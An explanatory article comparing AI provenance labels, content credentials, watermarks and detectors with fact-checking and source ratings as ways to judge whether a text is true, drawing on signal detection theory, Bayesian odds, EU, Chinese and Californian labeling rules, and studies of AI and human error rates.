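# AI labels, source ratings and fact-checking as ways to judge whether a text is true

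## How does asking who wrote a text differ from asking whether it is true?

An AI label is a visible notice that someone used artificial intelligence to make or alter content. Platforms such as TikTok and YouTube attach these labels to posts, and the European Union and China have adopted rules requiring them. Lawmakers hope that labels will help against false information. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), a study of labels on images, points out that the EU's AI Act lists disinformation among the risks it is meant to prevent. But an AI label describes how content was made, and a reader deciding whether to believe a post usually wants to know whether it is true. Other methods address that question more directly, by checking the claim, rating its publisher or asking a language model (the software behind chatbots) for a verdict.

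Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for a short text explaining that antibiotics kill bacteria but do nothing against the flu, which is a virus. The draft is accurate, and she publishes it after checking it for mistakes. Her neighbor writes a post without a chatbot, falsely claiming that the COVID-19 vaccine causes infertility. Claims like the neighbor's circulate outside this example. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) took a milder version from a collection compiled by Chilean fact-checkers and used it as one of 16 false headlines in an experiment, reported in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*.

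A platform that labeled AI content perfectly would put a notice on the pharmacist's post and none on the neighbor's. It would label a post based on whether AI produced the text, regardless of whether the text is true.

| Origin | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A chatbot's draft: antibiotics do not work against the flu | A chatbot's draft: the COVID-19 vaccine causes infertility |
| Human | A typed post: antibiotics do not work against the flu | A typed post: the COVID-19 vaccine causes infertility |

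An AI label tells readers whether AI wrote a text, but they want to know whether the text is true. Both AI and people write true and false posts, so the label helps readers judge truth only to the extent that false claims are more common in one group than in the other, and that depends on which texts are in circulation. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) studied images of faces in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, but they make the general point that a source label gives the viewer a category for the item and no evidence about the item itself.

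Both people and AI models write true and false texts. For *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) collected true and false tweets by Twitter users and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write true and false tweets on the same topics, including vaccines, antibiotics and the flat Earth. They asked 697 people to judge who wrote the tweets and whether they were accurate. Respondents did no better than chance on origin, with an average score of 0.50, but on accuracy they scored 0.91 for false tweets and 0.78 for true ones. So people who could not tell human tweets from AI tweets still judged accuracy fairly well, although the topics were well-known disputes and many respondents had probably seen the answers before. They had the most trouble with true tweets by humans, scoring 0.72. They recognized GPT-3's true tweets more often (0.84),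 but were slightly worse at spotting its false tweets than those by humans.

### Four defenses and what each one examines

Provenance is the record of who or what made a piece of content, when, and with which tools and edits. A provenance label shows readers part of that record. Meta's label reads "AI Info" and YouTube's reads "Altered or synthetic content", according to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of disclosure in journalism. Platforms base these labels on the uploader's own declaration, on records attached to the file or on software that looks for signs of AI. Whatever the basis, the label describes only how the text was made. On the pharmacist's post, it would be correct but would not help a patient who wonders about antibiotics.

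Claim-level verification compares one factual statement with evidence, regardless of who or what wrote it. A platform may show the resulting verdict as a veracity label, a notice that a claim is true, false or misleading. Professional fact-checkers work this way, as do the volunteers of Community Notes, the crowdsourced system on the social network X. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes the Community Notes process in detail. A contributor classifies a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why and links to sources, and other contributors rate the note. Under this defense, the chatbot's sentence about antibiotics should receive the same verdict as the same sentence typed by a person.

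A source reliability rating evaluates the publisher. A rating organization scores a newspaper or web domain on its practices and record, and that score applies to everything the outlet publishes, including articles that no rater has read. The pharmacist and her neighbor probably don't have such scores, but a rating would be relevant if the neighbor linked to a website.

Like ordinary verification, an AI fact-check examines a claim, but a language model writes the verdict or explanatory note. On X, a user can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and Grok, the platform's AI assistant, typically answers within seconds. About 90% of the answered requests that Wack and Warren collected concerned whether a claim was true, and 5% whether an image or video was authentic. Grok's verdict is itself AI-written text, so an accurate AI label would apply to it, and the user still has to work out whether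 the verdict is right.

### Two kinds of error

Wack and Warren call believing a false claim "incorrect acceptance" and doubting a true one "incorrect rejection". Someone who believes the neighbor's false claim may skip a vaccination, and someone who doubts the pharmacist's true claim may press a doctor for antibiotics that cannot help. Both errors are misperceptions, but most correction systems deal with incorrect acceptance. For example, Community Notes contributors can write a note saying that a post is "not misleading", but X will not display it under the post.

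People reject true information often enough for it to matter. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as far more accurate than false news. They were also somewhat better at recognizing false items as false than true items as true, so on average they erred toward doubt. Fact-checkers had already debunked the false items, so the result may overstate how well readers recognize subtler falsehoods. Still, Pfänder and Altay conclude from it that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news.

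A defense can reduce one error, such as believing false claims, while increasing the other, rejecting true ones. Researchers therefore distinguish discernment, which is how well people tell true claims from false ones, from response bias, which is how inclined they are to answer "true" or "false" whatever the claim. A simple count of false claims believed doesn't separate the two. The standard tool for separating them is signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, applied it to news.

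The calculation needs two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that a person judges true. The false alarm rate, FA, is the share of false claims that the person judges true. In the terms used above, FA is the rate of incorrect acceptance and 1 − H is the rate of incorrect rejection. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures discernment:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Response bias, written c, is

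c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones negative. The formulas are based on a model in which every claim strikes the reader as more or less believable. True claims form one bell curve along that scale and false claims form another, usually with the same spread. The distance between the two curves is d′. The reader believes claims above some threshold on the scale, and c is the position of that threshold. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reader is guessing. c is positive for a reader who leans toward "false" and negative for one who leans toward "true".

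In a hypothetical example, a person reads 50 true and 50 false health posts, sees a general warning that much health content online is unreliable, and then judges another 100 posts, equally difficult and again half true and half false.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True posts believed | 40 of 50 (H = 0.80) | 30 of 50 (H = 0.60) |
| False posts believed | 20 of 50 (FA = 0.40) | 10 of 50 (FA = 0.20) |
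| d′ | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 | 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Total errors | 30 | 30 |

A researcher who had tested only false posts would correctly report that the warning halved belief in them. But belief in true posts also fell, and the person makes as many mistakes as before. The warning changed only the threshold, leaving d′ the same. The result could be worse outside the laboratory, where true and false posts are rarely equal in number. In a feed with 90 true posts and 10 false ones, the same two sets of rates give 22 errors before the warning and 38 after it.

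Interventions against misinformation can make people more sceptical of true claims as well as false ones. In the online game Bad News, players act as someone who spreads disinformation so that they will recognize the tricks later. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analyzed the available data on the game with signal detection methods. *Re-examining the bad news game* summarizes their finding that, in all but two cases, the game made players more inclined to answer "false" without making them better at telling true from false. In one data set, with more than 14,000 online players and no control group, discernment did improve, but the shift toward "false" was more than twice as large. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) report survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.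 They found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in both false and accurate claims.

Researchers still disagree about how general the problem is. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, cites a meta-analysis in which training of the Bad News type did improve discernment overall. It also raises the possibility that some of the added skepticism is an artifact of study design, such as a test with too many false items. Discernment can also change without a change in overall skepticism. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports an experiment in which hurried participants became worse at telling true headlines from false ones (overall accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6%) but showed no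 general drift toward belief or doubt. An experiment on any of the four defenses therefore has to include true claims as well as false ones, to distinguish readers who have learned something from those who have merely become suspicious.

### Why "AI-generated" is not a yes-or-no property

Modern text often mixes human and AI writing, so it doesn't fit neatly into the table's separate categories for each. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million messages to the chatbot. About two-thirds of the messages about writing asked it to edit, critique, translate or otherwise modify text that the user supplied, and the other third asked for new text.

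In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish four degrees of AI involvement. Human-written text involves no AI. With low involvement, a model polishes the wording and grammar but doesn't change the organization or the facts. With high involvement, a person supplies a draft or a set of facts, and the model reorganizes and rephrases them without changing the factual content. In fully AI-generated text, a person gives only a topic or direction, and the model determines the rest.

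For a reader interested in truth, the last boundary in this scheme matters most, because only beyond it does the model supply the facts. A pharmacist who pastes in her own notes on antibiotics and asks for a readable version is still the source of every claim, even if almost none of her wording survives. If she types "write something about antibiotics and flu", the claims come from the model. The two requests could produce nearly the same post. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat involvement as a property of the writing process, which nobody can determine just by reading the finished text. Translations and summaries are also hard to place in this scheme. In a machine translation, the model may choose every word while all the facts come from the author. In a summary, the facts come from the original, but the model decides which ones to keep, and dropping a qualification can make a true statement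 false.

Researchers differ in how they classify text that combines human and AI writing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They count a page that a person wrote and a model revised the same as one that a model wrote from scratch. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, instead gave each of 995,629 LinkedIn posts a score between 0 and 1 for the extent of AI writing or editing. *MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate the edited parts of a text at the level of words. Turning a score for the extent of AI use into a yes-or-no label requires a threshold, and where to set it is a policy choice.

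Readers tend to take AI labels in their strongest sense. According to earlier research cited in *More Human or More AI?*, they take a plain "AI-generated" label on a news headline to mean that no human was involved. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) warns against disclosing grammar correction and full generation in the same way. It singles out prompts that add new content, because unverified additions can make a post look more credible. According to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), writers tend not to disclose AI use where readers would expect them to.

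The disclosure rule in the EU's AI Act has an exemption for text that a human has reviewed. The pharmacist's post might not need a label, because she read the draft before publishing it. If she had posted it unread, it might have needed one, even though its statement about antibiotics would be just as true.

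## What can a provenance label establish about a text?

The pharmacist's post will carry an AI label only if someone finds out that a chatbot drafted it. She can disclose this herself, or the chatbot's maker can attach a signed record to the text or leave a statistical pattern in its wording. Without any of these, a platform can run the post through detection software, which estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote it. These labels may look the same on screen, but they are based on very different evidence.

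### Self-disclosure

Only the writer can describe the whole writing process. The pharmacist knows whether she or the chatbot supplied the facts about antibiotics, and she can say which in a sentence. But readers have to take her word for it, and a writer who wants to deceive them has a reason not to disclose how the text was written.

Platforms' disclosure rules mostly concern pictures and sound. YouTube's March 2024 rule required creators to declare realistic altered or synthetic footage but exempted the use of AI to write a script. Under that rule, someone who reads a chatbot's false claims about vaccines on camera doesn't have to declare anything. Since 2023, however, Amazon has required authors who self-publish Kindle books to tell it about AI-generated text, even if they edited it heavily. They don't have to mention text that they wrote themselves and improved with AI.

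Newspapers seldom disclose AI use either. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers through a detector, which classified around 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. They examined 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found a disclosure in five. Some of the flagged articles may have been false positives, but disclosure would be common only if the detector were wrong about most of them. A reader therefore learns very little from the absence of a self-disclosed label.

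### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body, publishes the specification for content credentials, which are signed records of a file's history. Suppose the pharmacist's chatbot supports the standard. In the version that C2PA (2026) published in January, the process runs as follows:

1. The chatbot's software writes a set of statements about the text, called assertions. One of them has to list the actions performed, such as "created" or "edited". If a model generated the content, the entry includes a code for that, as C2PA explains in its guidance for developers.
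2. The software computes a hash of the text, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed even one letter. It stores the hash as another assertion, which ties the record to this text and no other.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private cryptographic key. A certificate from a recognized authority identifies the owner of the key. The software can also add a trusted time-stamp.
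4. It bundles the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the file or stores it elsewhere.
5. A reader's software later validates the manifest. It checks the signature, looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on a trust list, and recomputes the hash. If the text or the record has changed since the signing, the check fails.

When validation succeeds, the reader knows that a particular signer made these statements about exactly this text, but the statements could still be wrong. C2PA (2025) writes that content credentials make no "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". They show only that the data is well formed, intact and signed by someone on a known trust list. C2PA also acknowledges, in an explainer for the general public, that a file's history is not enough to establish whether its content is accurate.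 If a chatbot produced the false post about vaccines and infertility, for example, the chatbot's maker could sign a completely accurate manifest for it.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025), written with its British counterpart, compares provenance services to a notary, who confirms who signed a document and when. A notarized statement can still be false. With content credentials, the signer is often software. Since 2024, C2PA has intended its own trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software, so a valid signature may identify the writing tool but not the writer. Signers also choose most of what goes into the record. Under the standard, later editors may remove some assertions, but not the list of actions or the hash.

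Credentials are most useful to a reader who already trusts the signer. If a health agency signs its announcements, a patient can confirm that an announcement came from the agency and that nobody has altered it since. The patient still relies on the agency's reputation to believe what the announcement says.

C2PA designed its standard around media files and added a method for unstructured text only in December 2025. Photographs, PDFs and Word documents have a place for extra data inside the file, but a sentence pasted into a chat window does not. The new method encodes the manifest as invisible characters that stay with the text when someone copies and pastes it. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods in the newer version 2.4 of the specification: invisible characters for plain text, a marked block inside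 a comment for source code and similar formats, and a dedicated element for web pages. According to the documentation of another library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, developers are supposed to use the invisible characters only where no other method is feasible.

C2PA's specification for signing plain text is also contested. It uses invisible characters that Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, reserves for choosing between variant forms of a visible character. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the scheme breaks the rules for those characters. They suspect that the EU's marking duty made the scheme seem urgent, and they report that Microsoft planned to argue against enforcing that duty for plain text.

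Platforms that don't support the C2PA standard routinely strip or corrupt provenance data when they redistribute a file, according to C2PA's guidance for developers. C2PA therefore advises people not to distrust content merely because it lacks credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions*, which concern images, compare a picture without credentials to a box of cereal without a nutrition label. The buyer doesn't know what is inside, but the missing label doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

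### Watermarks

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it needs no attached data or invisible characters and is copied along with the text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known scheme.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at most points several tokens would fit. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token to randomly mark a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ (gamma), as "favored". It then slightly raises the odds that the model will choose a favored token. Because the favored set changes at every step, no particular word becomes frequent enough for a reader to notice.

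Anyone who holds the key can reconstruct the favored sets and count how many of a text's T tokens were favored at the point where they appear. Call this count g. A person who knows nothing about the sets will hit a favored token with probability γ each time, which gives γT favored tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that average:

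z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have about 100 favored tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the software counts 130, then z = 30 / 7.1 ≈ 4.2. Roughly one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high by chance. This calculation treats each token as a separate coin toss. A repeated phrase would count the same tosses more than once, so a careful detector ignores the repeats.

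Short texts are hard to mark because, for a given share of favored tokens, z grows with the length of the text. If 65% of the tokens are favored, as in the example, z is 0.3 × √T. A post of 40 tokens, 26 of them favored, scores only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 35 would score at least that high by chance. With the same share of favored tokens, a score of 4 requires about 180 tokens, which is longer than many social media posts.

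Editing weakens the pattern because the rewritten parts contain favored tokens only at the chance rate. If a person rewrites half of the 200-token text, the expected count of favored tokens drops from 130 to 115 and z from 4.2 to 2.1. A translation replaces all the words, so the count falls to about what chance would give. Predictable wording weakens the pattern even before any editing, because the software can steer the model only where it has a choice of words. A sentence such as "antibiotics do not work against viruses" leaves few alternatives. Google acknowledges in the developer documentation for its watermark, SynthID Text, that marking works less well on factual responses and that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

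Watermarking is nevertheless practical at scale. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of SynthID Text, which steers word choice in a different way, on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot. Users rated marked and unmarked responses about equally.

A high score is strong evidence that a model using that key chose much of the wording. It doesn't show who supplied the facts, so a chatbot's translation of a doctor's article can carry the full watermark. A low score may mean that a person wrote the text, the text was too short to test, the watermark was lost, or the text came from a model whose maker doesn't add this watermark.

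### Detectors

Detection software works without cooperation from the model's maker. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the software labels a text AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also mislabels more human writing, the same trade-off as between the two errors in judging truth.

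Early detectors were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text in the company's own evaluation and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The company withdrew it six months later, citing its low accuracy. The best commercial products are now much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source detector on texts of different genres and lengths. Pangram's rates of missed AI text and wrongly flagged human text were both close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. It was the only one of the four that could wrongly flag at most 0.5% of human texts without missing much AI text. The open-source detector did worse than the commercial ones. The reliability of a label based on AI detection therefore depends on which product was used and what threshold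 was set.

Some people are also good at detecting AI-generated text. The respondents in Spitale and colleagues' study could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones, but they were ordinary readers looking at very short texts. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the majority vote of five frequent chatbot users was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

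On a platform with one million human-written posts a day, even a false-positive rate of 0.5% means 5,000 wrong labels daily. The errors may also fall mainly on certain groups. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), seven detectors flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their sentences more predictable. Those detectors are now outdated, so the 61% figure is a poor guide to today's products, but any detector that relies on predictability carries the same risk.

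A detector's verdict is also harder for a wrongly accused writer to contest than a watermark score. The false-positive rate of a watermark test follows from the arithmetic above, but a detector's rate is measured on a sample of texts and may differ for other languages, genres or newer models. A detector also can't show whether the model supplied the facts or only rephrased them.

### What the law requires

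Lawmakers in the European Union, China and California have all adopted labeling rules, but they treat text differently.

| Rule | Who has to act | Does it cover text? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | Yes, with a machine-readable mark | August 2, 2026; for systems already on the market by then, December 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organizations and professionals who use such systems | Only text that informs the public on matters of public interest | August 2, 2026 |
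| China's labeling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Yes, with visible and hidden labels | September 1, 2025 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers with more than a million monthly users | No, only images, video and audio | August 2, 2026 |

The EU's later date for older systems comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The only transparency duty it postponed was machine-readable marking, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The extra time has now run out, so chatbot makers that offer their systems in the EU have to mark their output, however old the system is, unless it merely assists with standard editing or leaves the substance of the user's input largely unchanged. Violations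 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Act update*, a summary by Luxembourg's business federation, FEDIL. Text published before the rules applied doesn't have to be labeled retroactively.

The European Commission has supplemented the law with two documents. It published the first, the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, on June 10, 2026. Independent experts drafted the code, with separate sections for companies that build AI systems and those that publish the output. Companies that sign commit, among other things, to provide a way to check whether content came from their systems, and the code offers publishers an optional EU icon. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply, according to *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain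 AI systems*, the Commission's web page introducing the second document. That document is a set of guidelines interpreting Article 50. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but put off formal adoption until translations were ready. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duty to add a visible label has wide gaps. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a "deployer" as the person or organization using an AI system, excluding personal, non-professional use. If the pharmacist's neighbor had asked a chatbot to write the false post about vaccines and shared it privately as a hobbyist, Article 50(4) would not have required a label. Social networks that only distribute other people's content aren't deployers either.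 The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks, but the Act doesn't make them liable if they lose the marks.

China's measures, issued in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, also place duties on platforms. AI services must put a visible notice on generated text, for example at its beginning or end, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded content and label it according to the evidence they find. They state that content is AI-generated if the metadata shows it, that it may be AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and that it is suspected to be AI-generated if they merely detect traces of AI. Few other labels show readers how strong the evidence of origin is, but these notices still concern only origin, not whether the text is true.

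California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, to let users add visible ones, and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't apply to text. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start from January to August 2026 and requires large platforms, from January 1, 2027, to show users the provenance data that content already carries.

### The EU's exception for reviewed text

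In the EU, even AI-generated text on a matter of public interest can go without a visible label. Article 50(4) exempts text that a person has reviewed or exercised editorial control over, provided that a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, matters of public interest under the Commission's guidelines include politics, justice, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments open to public debate. If the pharmacist publishes her post about antibiotics for her pharmacy, she must either label it or qualify for the exception.

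A quick read-through would not qualify her for the exception. Another law firm, William Fry, reports in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* that the guidelines require the reviewer to examine the substance of the text, including its facts, and that an automated or superficial check isn't enough. The public must also be able to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility. If AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies signing the code can rely on their existing editorial review and professional standards when seeking the exception.

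With this exception, EU lawmakers accept accountability in place of a notice about origin. The pharmacist's text is still AI-generated after her review, and the chatbot's maker still has to put a machine-readable mark on it. But readers now have a named person who has checked the claims and whom they can hold to account for errors. An unlabeled text of this kind may therefore be the work of a person, AI-generated text for which someone has taken responsibility, or a violation of the rules. A label may mean only that nobody has taken responsibility for checking the text, although cautious publishers can also label text they have reviewed.

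The exception is more relevant to whether a text is true than the rest of Article 50 is, because it depends on a fact-check. It still doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the publisher carries out the review and can miss errors. The duty to choose between a label and a review covers only text that AI generated or manipulated, so it doesn't apply to the neighbor, who typed the false claim about vaccines without a chatbot.

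## When is machine origin evidence that a text is false?

Suppose a patient learns for certain that a chatbot drafted the pharmacist's post. That is a reason to doubt its claim about antibiotics only if AI use is more common among false posts than among true ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this difference should change the patient's confidence in the claim.

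The calculation is simplest in odds. If 10% of posts are false, there is one false post for every nine true ones, so the odds that a given post is false are 1 to 9. Learning that AI wrote the post multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds of falsehood afterwards = odds of falsehood before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(AI-written | false) / P(AI-written | true)

The ratio is the share of false posts that AI wrote divided by the share of true posts that AI wrote. AI origin is evidence of falsehood if the ratio is above 1, evidence of truth if it is below 1, and no evidence either way if it is exactly 1.

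### An illustrative feed

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a feed of 1,000 posts, 100 of them false, at two levels of AI use.

| | Moderate AI use | Near-universal AI use |
|---|---|---|
| False posts written by AI | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| True posts written by AI | 360 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 | 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06 |
| Chance that an AI-written post is false | 60 of 420, or 14% | 95 of 905, or 10.5% |
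| Chance that a human-written post is false | 40 of 580, or 7% | 5 of 95, or 5% |

With moderate AI use, learning that a post is AI-written raises the odds that it is false from 1:9 to 1:6, a probability of 14%. A reader who rejected every AI-written post would avoid 60 false posts and lose 360 true ones. An AI-written post on this feed would be more likely false than true only if the ratio exceeded 9, for example if AI wrote 90% of the false posts and less than 10% of the true ones.

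When nearly everyone writes with AI, learning that a post is AI-written raises the probability that it is false only from 10% to 10.5%. Learning that a post is human-written becomes somewhat more informative, because it halves the odds that the post is false. But only 95 of the 1,000 posts are human-written, and this advantage would disappear if people who spread falsehoods learned to pass off AI text as their own.

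These figures assume that the reader knows a post's true origin. In practice she sees only whether it has a label, which may be wrong because a detector made a mistake or missing because nobody disclosed the AI use. Suppose, with moderate AI use, honest writers label half of their AI-written posts and the writers of false posts label a tenth of theirs. The labels then appear on 180 true posts and 6 false ones, so only 3% of labeled posts are false. On such a feed, an AI label would be evidence that a post is true.

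Origin also matters less once the reader has checked the claim itself. If a claim has a 10% chance of being false and passes a check that supports 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, the chance that it is false falls to about 0.6%. If AI origin still has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 after the check, it raises that chance to 0.9%. Without the check, AI origin would have raised the chance from 10% to 14%. After a conclusive check, such as finding the same statement about antibiotics in current medical guidelines, origin adds no further evidence. Finding the text plausible is a weak check, since a chatbot can make a false claim sound as plausible as a true one.

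### How much misinformation is made with AI?

Real data supply some of the numbers in this calculation, but not enough to work out the ratio. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that includes fact-checking organizations, counts how many of its members' fact-checks concern content made or altered with AI. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports 210 of 1,361 in June, or 15%. That was four percentage points more than in May, probably because of a fashion for AI-generated videos of football fans. In February the count was 211 of 1,253, or 17%, down three points from January (EDMO, 2026). The share has risen and fallen during 2026, and most of the fact-checks did not concern AI content.

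Fact-checkers often can't be sure whether AI was involved. For *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) collected 112 articles by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that concerned possible AI content. Only 33 said unequivocally that AI had played a part, and another 13 said it almost certainly had.

Fact-checkers also choose what to check, so their output is not a random sample of false content. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) avoids this problem by sampling posts from October 2025 in proportion to their views. The sample covered the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics in four EU countries, and professional fact-checkers judged each post. They found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the false or misleading posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube,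 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and none on LinkedIn. They did not try to identify AI-written text, which is much harder to recognize by eye, so the figures don't measure how many of the posts a chatbot wrote.

The study gives no matching figure for AI use in the other posts, and without it nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio. On TikTok, for example, about a quarter of the sampled posts were false or misleading, so the starting odds that a post is misleading are 1 to 3. If 8% of the remaining posts also contained AI visuals, the ratio would be 3, and a post with AI visuals would be as likely to be misleading as not. If 24% of them did, the ratio would be 1, and AI visuals would be no evidence that a post was misleading.

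Researchers have measured how much text is AI-written overall, but not separately for true and false pages. Visokay and colleagues put the average share at 24% of web pages for August 2026. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most central sites, such as large platforms and global institutions, to 27.5% on the least central ones, which include small businesses and personal pages. Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* reports a much lower figure, one in ten, for a random sample of pages from July. Both teams used the same web archive, but Pew looked only at English-language pages, while Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages and corrected for detector errors. Pew's account of its method, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reports signs of AI authorship in 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

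Dividing EDMO's 15% by the 24% for the web would not show that AI origin makes a claim more likely to be true, because EDMO's examples of AI content are images and videos, whereas the web figure concerns text. Even a properly measured ratio might partly reflect where AI text appears. If little-known sites use more AI and also make more errors, AI origin will predict errors across the web, but it may not help predict them once a reader knows which site she is on.

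### Is AI text less accurate than human text?

Another way to estimate the ratio is to compare error rates. AI origin is evidence of falsehood exactly when AI-written claims are false more often than human-written ones in the same pool of texts.

Chatbots make many errors on some subjects. Researchers rated half of chatbots' answers to health questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). In a study by Forum AI, nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers to questions about elections contained at least one factual error, as Bloomberg reported in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). To show that AI origin is evidence that a text is false, researchers would also need the error rate of people writing about the same questions. *An Empirical Analysis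 of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) classifies the mistakes people make by studying published corrections.

Direct comparisons have not always found AI text less accurate than human text. *Sem-Detect* (2026) tested whether factual errors could identify AI-written peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. It used reviews of 30 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2021. A language model compared each claim in the reviews with the paper and flagged only clear falsehoods, such as saying that the paper lacked an experiment it contained. Human reviews averaged 0.32 such errors, while AI reviews averaged between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the model, even though they usually made more claims. In this small sample, AI origin was evidence of accuracy. However, the models that wrote the reviews were given the papers, and they may have avoided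 errors by making less specific comments than the human reviewers.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between AI text and factual errors across the web. They sampled newly published English-language sites in each of 33 months between 2022 and 2025. By mid-2025, about 35% of the new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Months with more AI text did not have a higher rate of false statements. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Most of the US adults they surveyed, however, believed that false information was becoming more common as AI text spread.

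This is weak evidence that AI and human text are equally accurate. With only 33 data points, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and other changes over those three years could have hidden one. It also compared months rather than individual pages, so it cannot show whether the errors were on the AI-written pages. It does count against the idea that AI text has made the web dramatically less accurate.

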